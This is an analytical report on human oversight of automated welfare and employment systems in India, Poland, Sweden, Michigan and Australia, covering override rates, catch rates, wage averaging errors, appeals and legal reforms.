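The Ministry of Rural Development has given Parliament no figures for the photographs that officials checked or rejected, or for the wages they restored. Its July answer and its 19 August answer, *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), both list "verification of photographs at various levels" as an improvement to the system, but neither includes these figures.

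The indirect evidence is inconclusive. The Hans India's *MGNREGA Faces Widespread Scrutiny As Audit Uncovers Fake Projects* reports that inspectors visited more than 1,000 worksites and found inflated attendance sheets among other abuses. Their work covered April to November 2025, so some of the inflated sheets may date from before the order. LibTech India found that the number of days worked between July and September 2025 fell by 23.6 per cent from the same months of 2024. Stricter checks could have removed false attendance, or the new rules could have kept genuine workers away. LibTech India also points to tight budgets, and does not try to separate the causes.

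### Social audits

The NREGA Sangharsh Morcha wanted the ministry to withdraw the app, bring back paper attendance sheets and give each worker a slip for each day's attendance. It also called for properly funded and staffed social audits, which the 2005 law already required. In a social audit, villagers compare the official records with what they know and discuss the results at a public meeting.

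This kind of review can catch both errors. A woman who hears that the record shows her absent for a week can object, and her neighbours can confirm that she was there. They can also point out that a man on the list has been working in another state since spring. A clerk with a photograph can't know either of these things. But the audit comes after payday, so a worker who needs the money that week has to borrow or go without.

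Social audits have also failed in practice. Organiser's *CAG flags large-scale irregularities in rural housing works* (2026) reports CAG's finding that social audits in Karnataka missed irregularities, including altered geotagged photographs. Villagers may not dare to contradict a powerful council leader in public, and an audit's findings achieve little if nobody acts on them. Kerala's employment guarantee council was supposed to report each year on the state's response to social audits. According to CAG's *Monitoring, Grievance redressal and Social Audit*, the council prepared reports for only two of the years examined, and none had reached the state legislature by March 2024.

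Individual complaints fared little better in Rajasthan. An ombudsman there is supposed to decide a case within 30 days, but the CAG found 159 complaints pending in February 2025, 99 of them more than a year old. More money for social audits would help only if officials also had to correct the records and pay the wages owed.

### The law that replaced the scheme

Parliament passed a replacement for MGNREGA in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), a government explainer, says the new law raises guaranteed work from 100 to 125 days a year. The law keeps the NMMS app and the face authentication that the ministry had already added to it under MGNREGA.

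Face matching should make it harder to use a photograph of a bush as proof that ten labourers attended. But it also causes wrongful denials, like those anganwadi workers had already experienced with their own app. Kuruva and Buddha describe a case in Raichur, before the new law took effect, in which about 30 workers waited five hours at a worksite and the app registered only one of them in nearly 45 minutes of attempts. They also report that the app can accept a video of an absent worker's face, so face matching does not rule out faked attendance.

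The government promises "suitable exception handling provisions" for technical failures, but the explainer does not specify who decides on exceptions, on what evidence or how quickly. According to the explainer, officials may not refuse work merely because a worker's e-KYC is pending. That protects many people, since 9.5 million active workers had not completed e-KYC in May 2026. The law also provides for weekly public disclosure of records and stronger social audits, which could give workers a chance to find a day missing from their records before wages go out.

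The most direct change for reviewers is that the share of spending available for administration rises from 6 to 9 per cent. If that share applies to the whole planned outlay of about Rs 1.51 trillion, the increase is about Rs 45 billion a year, or around Rs 14,000 a month for each village council. This would pay for roughly one more person per council at the upper end of an anganwadi worker's honorarium. But the same money also has to cover training and existing staff's pay, and the government has not set aside any of it for checking attendance.

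## Job centres in Poland and Sweden: caseworkers free to overrule a score

Counsellors in Polish job centres, like ration officials in Telangana, could overrule their software if they gave a reason. According to the labour ministry, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Swedish caseworkers, who used a similar tool, departed from it in more than one case in eight. Research on the two systems gives good reasons to doubt that this difference shows the Swedes used their own judgement and the Poles did not.

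### How 24 answers became a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring tool to decide which unemployed people could apply for training, subsidised jobs and other programmes. Places were scarce, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people received this kind of help in 2011. Just before the reform, around 90 per cent belonged to groups with legal priority, so the priority rules did little to narrow down who should get a place.

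The new tool used 24 pieces of information. The software took eight from the job centre's records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to choose one of three profiles.

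One question was what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and taking a job without a contract. Under the ministry's handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a sign of a good attitude. That included willingness to work without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one.

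The table shows what each profile allowed. The shares come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

| Profile | "Employment potential" | What the person could apply for | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Job placement and start-up subsidies, with other services only if the job centre thought them justified | 2% |
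| II | Average | The widest range, including counselling, training and subsidised jobs | 65% |
| III | Lowest | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones where they existed | 33% |

People in profile II also had more duties and could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but the special and outsourced programmes hardly existed, so most of them got no help at all. When the tool wrongly placed someone in profile III, the effect was close to a wrongful denial.

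The tool probably misplaced people often. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to meet preset targets of 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent. The ministry estimated that this would change the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people, far more than counsellors moved by overriding results. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards, partly because its data were unreliable and its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

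### An override rate of 0.58 per cent

The best-documented figure for overrides comes from a letter the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the letter in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, reporting that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of all profiling cases, including those in which nobody had any reason to object. The article does not give the number of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing later research, put corrections at below 4 per cent. The two figures are compatible, since the letter dates from the system's second year and the later research could draw on data up to 2016.

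According to the same letter, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with a change rate of 0.58 per cent because each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to deal with in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, the rate would mean between one and two changes per counsellor. About half the counsellors therefore knew how to override the tool and had met at least one case they thought deserved it.

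In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's country report *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff were reluctant to override the tool despite being critical of it. Automation bias may have affected some counsellors, but it can't explain why others accepted results from a tool they thought was bad.

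### Four kinds of pressure on counsellors

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used several research methods to study how Polish counsellors oversaw the tool. It groups the influences on them into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Wider research on the same system provides examples of each.

Ministry policy made overriding a profile more trouble than accepting it. Only counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The ministry's training material also encouraged one kind of override, telling counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. That advice helps catch people who game the interview, but it does little for people whom the score has underrated.

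Counsellors in the job centres had little time for judgement. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions. Many interviews took place in open-plan or shared offices, where a person might not want to talk about an illness.

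Job centres also had financial reasons to leave people in profile III. Centres with better employment figures received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager told the researchers that "you have to pick raisins", meaning that staff should choose the clients most likely to succeed. A counsellor said that having people in profile III was a big plus because she did not have to take care of them. Some job centres saw them only twice a year, but saw people in profile II as often as once a week. A counsellor who moved someone from profile III to profile II could therefore expect more work on a client who was less likely to improve the figures.

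Counsellors also had different ideas of their role. Officially, the tool was advisory and the counsellor made the decision. In practice, according to HIIG's article, many treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

The software discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. When a counsellor went to change one, it displayed a highlighted warning that the system registered all such changes. It also limited what counsellors could record. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but these did not include homelessness or a criminal record, which unemployed people often mentioned.

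### Discretion that left no trace

Counsellors could get a different profile without using the override function, because the result depended on answers they entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe what staff did when a homeless person's main obstacle was missing from the list. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the person had no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was personal hygiene. Another asked further questions until she found a listed problem that also applied, such as poor health. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the automated score.

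According to GISWatch, staff also sometimes adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. This might give someone access to a training course that the tool would have refused. When counsellors did this by choosing suitable answers, the computer recorded an ordinary interview and an accepted result, so the records showed nothing for a supervisor to ask about. When an anganwadi worker feeds a child without a face match, by contrast, the app's records have a gap that a supervisor can ask about.

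Even counsellors with no particular result in mind had to use discretion. If a man said he would commute three hours a day for a good enough wage, the counsellor had to decide whether to tick the box for long commutes. The ministry advised counsellors not to show unemployed people the questionnaire or the possible answers, so that people could not tailor what they said. The man therefore could not see which box the counsellor had ticked or correct a mistake. One unemployed person told the researchers that he had not known he was being profiled and had never learned his profile.

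These accounts show that counsellors shaped results through the answers, but not how often. Counsellors therefore departed from the tool in more than 0.58 per cent of cases, though how many more is unknown. Some of these hidden departures will have helped people whom the questionnaire did not suit. Others, such as sending homeless people straight to profile III, took help away from people who may have needed it most, and there was no appeal procedure.

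### How the Polish system ended

The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had campaigned against the system and persuaded the national ombudsman to challenge it in the Constitutional Tribunal. According to a tribunal document, the ombudsman complained that a person's profile was fundamental to getting help, yet the law gave no adequate way to contest it.

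In 2018 the Tribunal found the rules on data unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, listed the personal data that job centres could use for profiling. The ruling therefore sets no standard for how much power or time a human reviewer needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that moving the list into an act would have fixed the legal defect without changing the algorithm. The government instead abandoned profiling after five years of operation (Flaszyńska, 2020).

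### Sweden's nearly random meetings

The Polish research explains why counsellors rarely overrode the tool, but it doesn't show whether overriding it more often would have left unemployed people better off. Rambjer (2025) examined that question in Sweden in *Prediction versus Discretion*, using 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022.

The Swedish Public Employment Service used an algorithm to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months. It combined 26 pieces of information into a score and recommended either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching, training or a language course. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score, then met the jobseeker remotely and made the decision. By the agency's own count, the algorithm classified only 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification.

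A simple comparison between jobseekers whose recommendations caseworkers followed and those whose recommendations they overruled would be misleading. If the second group found fewer jobs, the overrides might have harmed them, or caseworkers might have picked out people with problems that the algorithm had missed. Rambjer could separate these explanations because jobseekers chose a free time slot online without knowing whom they would meet, and the agency distributed the slots among caseworkers in no systematic way.

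Suppose one caseworker overrules 5 per cent of recommendations and another overrules 20 per cent. If clients are booked almost at random and there are enough meetings, the two groups of clients will be alike on average in age, health and motivation, including in ways that no database records. If the second caseworker's clients find fewer jobs, differences between the clients can't be the reason. Rambjer checked whether characteristics such as sex, education, country of birth and age predicted which kind of caseworker a person met, and found only negligible relationships.

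Caseworkers who overruled often might still have differed in other ways, such as giving worse advice. This is less of a concern in Sweden because private firms provided the coaching and a separate unit monitored people's job searches, so the caseworker's main influence was the decision itself.

### What happened when Swedish caseworkers disagreed

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases, but the rate depended heavily on what the tool had recommended.

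| Tool's recommendation | Decisions | Caseworkers departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent job search | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

The average effect on jobseekers was small and negative. Rambjer estimates that, compared with always following the tool, the average amount of deviation reduced the chance of finding full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points and earnings over the same period by about 3 per cent. The effect on employment within twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant. Earnings over twelve months were also about 3 per cent lower, but that estimate is significant only when Rambjer adjusts for the share of each caseworker's clients whom the tool would have sent to independent search.

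Part of this loss could be temporary, since caseworkers sent more people to programmes than the tool recommended, and people on a course have less time to look for work. But Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which people the caseworkers chose, not how many. Among jobseekers whom caseworkers assigned to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 points lower than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure.

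Caseworkers seem to have had some ability to judge people's prospects. They had to record why they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance, and in 502 cases they wrote that the person had a good chance of finding work without it. These people's employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above the average that Rambjer estimated for all jobseekers. The evidence is weak, because the 502 may have differed from other jobseekers to begin with. Rambjer's preferred explanation is that caseworkers were trying to pick the people who would benefit most from a programme, and often picked wrongly.

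The recorded reasons also show that many departures did not reflect disagreement with the prediction. The most common reason, in 1,164 cases, was that the person already had some work or was about to start a job. In another 448 cases the person sat on a company's board, which made them ineligible for a programme. In these cases, caseworkers were applying rules to facts that the algorithm did not have. In a further 195 cases the jobseeker had declined the help. Respecting their wishes may have been reasonable, but few of them found work soon, and their employment rate was 32 percentage points below the average.

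Overrides also made access to programmes more equal. The tool recommended a programme to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than their job prospects justified, by Rambjer's estimate. Caseworkers narrowed the gap almost entirely by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, which left the shares at 15.3 and 12.7 per cent. The overrides lowered employment among the Swedish-born and had no clear effect among immigrants. Whether the caseworkers improved on the tool therefore depends partly on how much one values equal access.

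### Limits of the Swedish study

The follow-up lasts only a year for most purposes, and some training may take longer to have an effect. The study also leaves out people whom the agency did not book at random. They include anyone under 25, people sent to special programmes after long-term unemployment, and people who went to a local office because they needed an interpreter or had no electronic ID. Caseworkers may make more of a difference for these groups, whose circumstances fit a standard form less well.

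The agency did not record each final decision in one place, so Rambjer had to infer many of them from later events. If the tool recommended intensive support and the person had neither started a programme nor gone to a local office within three months, Rambjer counted this as a decision for independent search. Someone who found a job while waiting for a course would therefore be counted as an override. This could inflate the 53.7 per cent figure by an unknown amount.

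The findings also apply to an older tool, which the agency replaced in April 2023 with one that shows caseworkers the most important factors behind each prediction. In *Prediction versus discretion*, Fredriksson and Rambjer describe a wider project that also covers whether caseworkers perform differently from the algorithm for women and men, or for people with and without a foreign background.

The task also differs from most of the Indian cases. A caseworker can't prove at a first meeting that a forecast about the next six months is wrong, whereas Bismillah Bee could show that her husband did not own a car. Poor results from overruling forecasts are therefore weak evidence against letting officials correct a false database match.

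### Reading an override rate

An override rate is the share of reviewed results that reviewers change. A catch rate is the share of the system's wrong results, among those reviewed, that reviewers recognise as wrong. The table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 results and override every result they think is wrong.

| Office | Wrong results | Overrides | Overrides that corrected a wrong result | Override rate | Catch rate |
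|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 45 | 5% | 45% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 100% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B overturns 45 sound results and misses nearly all the wrong ones. Office C catches every error, yet it would look like a rubber stamp judged by its override rate alone. Calculating a catch rate requires someone to establish the right answer independently, including in cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

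If the error rate is known, a low override rate limits the share of errors that overrides can have corrected. If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, for example, the formal changes counsellors made in 0.58 per cent of cases could have corrected at most about 6 per cent of the errors. Nobody has measured the tool's real error rate, and this limit does not cover corrections that counsellors made by choosing different answers.

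A high rate of disagreement does not prove careful review either. The Swedish tool recommended independent search to 91 per cent of people, so a caseworker who ignored it and sent everyone to search alone would still have disagreed with it in 9 per cent of cases. Caseworkers can also agree with a tool by coincidence. Rambjer found no jump in caseworkers' decisions at the cut-off where the tool's recommendation switched, so they seem to have given the recommendation no weight in borderline cases, even when they agreed with it.

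Rules about who may override the tool also affect how often it is overridden. In 2022 a Swedish caseworker needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the tool's advice, and Rambjer's data contain no such moves. Their absence is weak evidence of how often caseworkers thought someone needed that help.

Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who see similar cases. Swedish caseworkers sent between 71 and 97 per cent of their clients to search for work alone, although the booking system gave them similar clients on average. Some of that spread is chance, but Rambjer's tests confirm that the decision also depended on which caseworker a person met. Override rates differed little between caseworkers who chose better than the tool (12.2 per cent of cases) and those who chose worse (13.9 per cent), so Rambjer could tell the two groups apart only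 by using tax records to see which of their clients had found work.

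## Automated fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia

Michigan and Australia used software to review benefits that people had already received and demand money back, whereas the Polish and Swedish tools influenced who would receive help in future. In both Michigan and Australia, the authorities estimated people's earnings for a particular week or fortnight from a total for a much longer period, and held it against people if they did not reply.

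### How a mismatch became a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a state report described the system as designed to run without human intervention. The agency also reportedly cut about a third of its staff around that time.

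*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days for people who used electronic notices and 14 days for those who used paper. If the claimant missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers produced the same finding even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

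The questionnaire gave people little reason to reply. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to state clearly that the enquiry was about fraud and how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the old form's warning that not replying would lead to a fraud finding. Notices often went to an online account. The bankruptcy lawyer Gerdes (2016) pointed out in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* that they usually arrived long after a person's benefits had ended, when she had no reason to check the account.

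The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Claimants sometimes contributed to the problem. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits.

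Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. When it had no reliable weekly figures, it could divide a person's quarterly earnings evenly among the weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 a week while she claimed benefits. One notice to Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants, said she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

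### The 93 per cent figure and the final count

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to re-examine old ones. The often-repeated error rate of 93 per cent comes from an early stage of this review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, an article in a union newspaper, reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases behind that figure.

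The final official rate was lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of findings that the software had made alone and 44 per cent of those it had referred to an investigator. The table also includes a recheck of cases waiting for a hearing, from FOX 17 (2015), and interim figures from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

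| Findings re-examined | Date | Number | Not upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases waiting for a hearing | September 2015 | 7,328 | 6,746 | 92% |
| First review of automatic findings | 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Findings with staff involvement, interim | May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Software alone, final | August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator, final | August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

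The 93 per cent figure is therefore genuine but covers only some of the cases. Later writers have applied it more widely. For example, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nearly 40,000 accused applicants.

The agency also changed its count of cases in each group. In May 2017 it reported more than 20,000 automatic findings and about 28,000 with some staff involvement. Three months later it reported 40,195 automatic findings and 22,589 with staff involvement, and did not explain the difference in its announcement. If it moved cases from one group to the other, the comparison between the two final rates is less reliable.

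The agency said that in most cases where it reversed a fraud finding, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Of the reversals it had made by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement, 72 per cent were of findings that relied on averaged wages. The federal Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. A few people who had lied may have escaped a penalty as a result. But the agency had fined everyone whose finding relied on averaged wages without evidence of what they earned in the relevant weeks.

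### What the investigators may have contributed

Human involvement probably reduced errors, but the two final rates don't establish that it halved them. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, who might explain a mismatch that no database could. In 15 per cent of the reversals the agency had made by May 2017, it had reached the claimant and learned something new.

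But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence or easier-to-reach claimants. Their findings would then have been more accurate even if they had accepted everything the software sent them.

The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out every accusation that an investigator had rejected. Without those cases, it is impossible to calculate the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong accusations that investigators rejected. In one hypothetical case, the software sends investigators 1,000 accusations, of which 850 are wrong, the same share as in the automatic cases. If the investigators reject 732 of the wrong ones and none of the 150 sound ones, their catch rate is 86 per cent, and 44 per cent of the remaining findings are wrong, which matches the published error rate. In another, only 440 of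 the 1,000 accusations are wrong and the investigators approve all 1,000. The error rate is still 44 per cent, but the catch rate is zero.

Some of the human involvement was also slight. The District Court found that staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer. In three cases against Kristen Mendyk, records show that an employee opened the file. But the decisions are marked "batch", the label for an automatic action. They took several seconds and happened between 8 pm and 1 am. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made them.

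Employees' names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's file. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a later notice was returned as undeliverable. After she gave the agency a new address, it did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding less than three weeks later. She won a late appeal in 2017. Examiners who must treat a missing reply as fraud can reach the wrong result even if they read the whole file.

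CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but under its plan examiners would need a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive for claimants. Even if the agency had kept an examiner on every case, the examiner would have had reasons to agree with the software, much like the Polish counsellors who had to justify only their overrides.

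Staff were also short of time. Older cases took up 33 per cent of the agency's workload and were more complicated than new ones, according to a September 2014 CSG report cited by Government Technology. MiDAS was adding to them by reopening claims from as far back as 2007. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency therefore had no financial warning that something was wrong, though the fund's growth does not prove that officials wanted false accusations.

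### Appeals and compensation in Michigan

The agency counted 4,955 cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which people had not appealed, so only about 7 per cent went through the appeal system. The state corrected about 44,000 findings only because it re-examined cases without waiting for complaints, which it did after a federal lawsuit and pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress. In Telangana, by contrast, the published recheck figures cover only families who applied.

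The agency was less generous to people who complained late. Steve Gray, the director of a legal clinic for unemployed people, said it was still contesting the cases of claimants who never received a notice and took more than a year to find out they had been accused, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017).

Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. The hearing office returned his case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that he and others could seek damages from the state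 for taking their property without a fair process.

Administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, but they had more difficulty challenging its methods. In a case Gerdes describes, a judge ruled that the agency had denied a man due process by accusing him of lying without identifying the false statement. An appeals commission overturned the ruling, saying the judge had exceeded his authority.

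The state settled the Bauserman case for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people were due to share the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024). The agency said about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had paid or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). In 2017, the agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds.

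The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* had less success against individual officials. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. This puts a person back into the decision, but it does not by itself stop the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting money before it has dealt with an appeal, which a later class action accused it of doing. The agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) says the case concerned workers ordered to repay benefits before the agency could determine whether they had protested or appealed on time. A judge gave final approval to a $55 million settlement in May 2025,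 according to Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025).

### How averaging created false debts in Australia

Australia's scheme, which critics named Robodebt, made the same kind of estimate over a whole year. Centrelink, the government's benefit service, paid people according to their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office had only their total earnings for a year or a longer stretch of employment. When the two records did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the scheme divided the tax figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as actual earnings.

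In a simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Ben also earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, but he hides his wages and claims the full benefit in those same fortnights. Both earn A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

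| | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Correct benefit | Overpaid per fortnight | Debt after 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, in fact | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Ben, in fact | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| Either, after averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$450 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives both people the same debt, although Anna owes nothing and Ben owes more than the calculation shows. No adjustment to the formula would fix this, because an annual total does not show how their cases differ. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has ended. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the government already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady earnings.

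### Fewer checks and many more notices

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch used to start an investigation, in which a compliance officer looked at the person's file and could ask an employer for pay records. Someone in Anna's position might never have heard about the mismatch, because her payslips would have shown she had stopped work before claiming.

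From 2016 Centrelink sent the mismatch to the recipient and directed them to an online form. Officers no longer examined each case first or routinely obtained the employer's records. The software was very simple, and according to Carney, the government fully automated an existing process by withdrawing human investigation and oversight.

This allowed Centrelink to go from starting about 20,000 of these reviews a year to sending about 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. If an officer needs one hour to check a mismatch, 20,000 checks a year would occupy about 12 full-time staff, and 20,000 a week would occupy more than 600. Keeping the old checks at the new volume would have used up much of the money the government hoped to save.

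Recipients had to do the work that officers had stopped doing. Australian law required the government to have evidence that a person owed a debt, but Robodebt required the person to show that they did not, which could mean finding payslips from a job they had left years before. Anna would have to contact her former employer, which might have closed, and Centrelink would apply the average if she could not get the payslips. Carney argues that the scheme reversed the burden of proof and left officials with no real evidence for their decisions.

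The scheme raised a total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to figures Carney takes from the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$2,200 per debt.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal had trained, independent reviewers who could hear a case afresh and replace Centrelink's decision with their own, which let them cancel these debts. They had time to examine the calculations, and from early 2017 some of them ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Carney, a law professor and an expert on this history, was then a tribunal member and made several of these rulings himself.

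The government complied with the rulings in individual cases but kept using the method for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where it would have had to defend averaging and the tribunal would have published its ruling. The lower level did not normally publish its social security rulings, and they did not bind other members or Centrelink. A recipient could therefore receive a debt identical to one the tribunal had already rejected and have no way to learn about the earlier case.

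A government department may have ordinary reasons not to appeal, such as deciding that a debt of A$2,000 is not worth the legal fees or that a ruling depended on one person's circumstances. These reasons are less convincing when tribunal members reject the method itself and the department is using it hundreds of thousands of times. In an earlier book chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), Carney wrote that this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it".

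According to the same chapter, tribunal members corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts. That is about 400 of the 794,000 debts. Their catch rate may have been high, since they understood the flaw and had the power to act on it. But the tribunal's correction rate was almost zero, because so few people appealed and a successful appeal had no effect on anyone else's debt. More time or training for its members would have done little to raise the correction rate.

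Other safeguards did not stop the scheme either. According to Carney, ombudsman offices failed to examine whether it was legal, and parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert submissions they needed to find the flaw. The scheme ended after the Federal Court declared an averaged debt unlawful in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, more than three years after the online system began. Carney contrasts this delay with 1977, when a challenge to the refusal of unemployment payments over the summer break reached a High Court ruling within months.

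### Could an individual review now correct the system?

Australia has since made most of the changes to its review system that the Royal Commission recommended. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The new tribunal has a panel that can take up cases of wider importance and publish guidance for later ones, which should make it harder for a department to lose repeatedly without anyone noticing.

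Carney tests the reforms by imagining two future schemes, one like Robodebt in every way except that it is legal, and another that uses a sophisticated machine learning or language model. For each, he asks whether people would know that software had made the decision, whether they could get their own case reviewed, whether a successful review would lead to action for everyone else affected, and whether the government would then fix the problem.

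He concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct their own cases. They do much less about errors that affect everyone. The new powers to deal with such errors are promising but untested, and the government can still keep the workings of a scheme secret. Ministers and officials also have a reason to resist a general correction if it would cost them the savings that led them to automate.

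This is a demanding test because the scheme is assumed to be legal. The Federal Court could end Robodebt because averaging did not meet the legal standard for proving a debt. Software that matches people to the wrong records might operate under a valid law and still get thousands of cases wrong. Each person could win by showing the mistake in their own file, but that would not give a court grounds to stop the scheme. Carney doubts that the old system would have ended either of his imagined schemes without a change of government.

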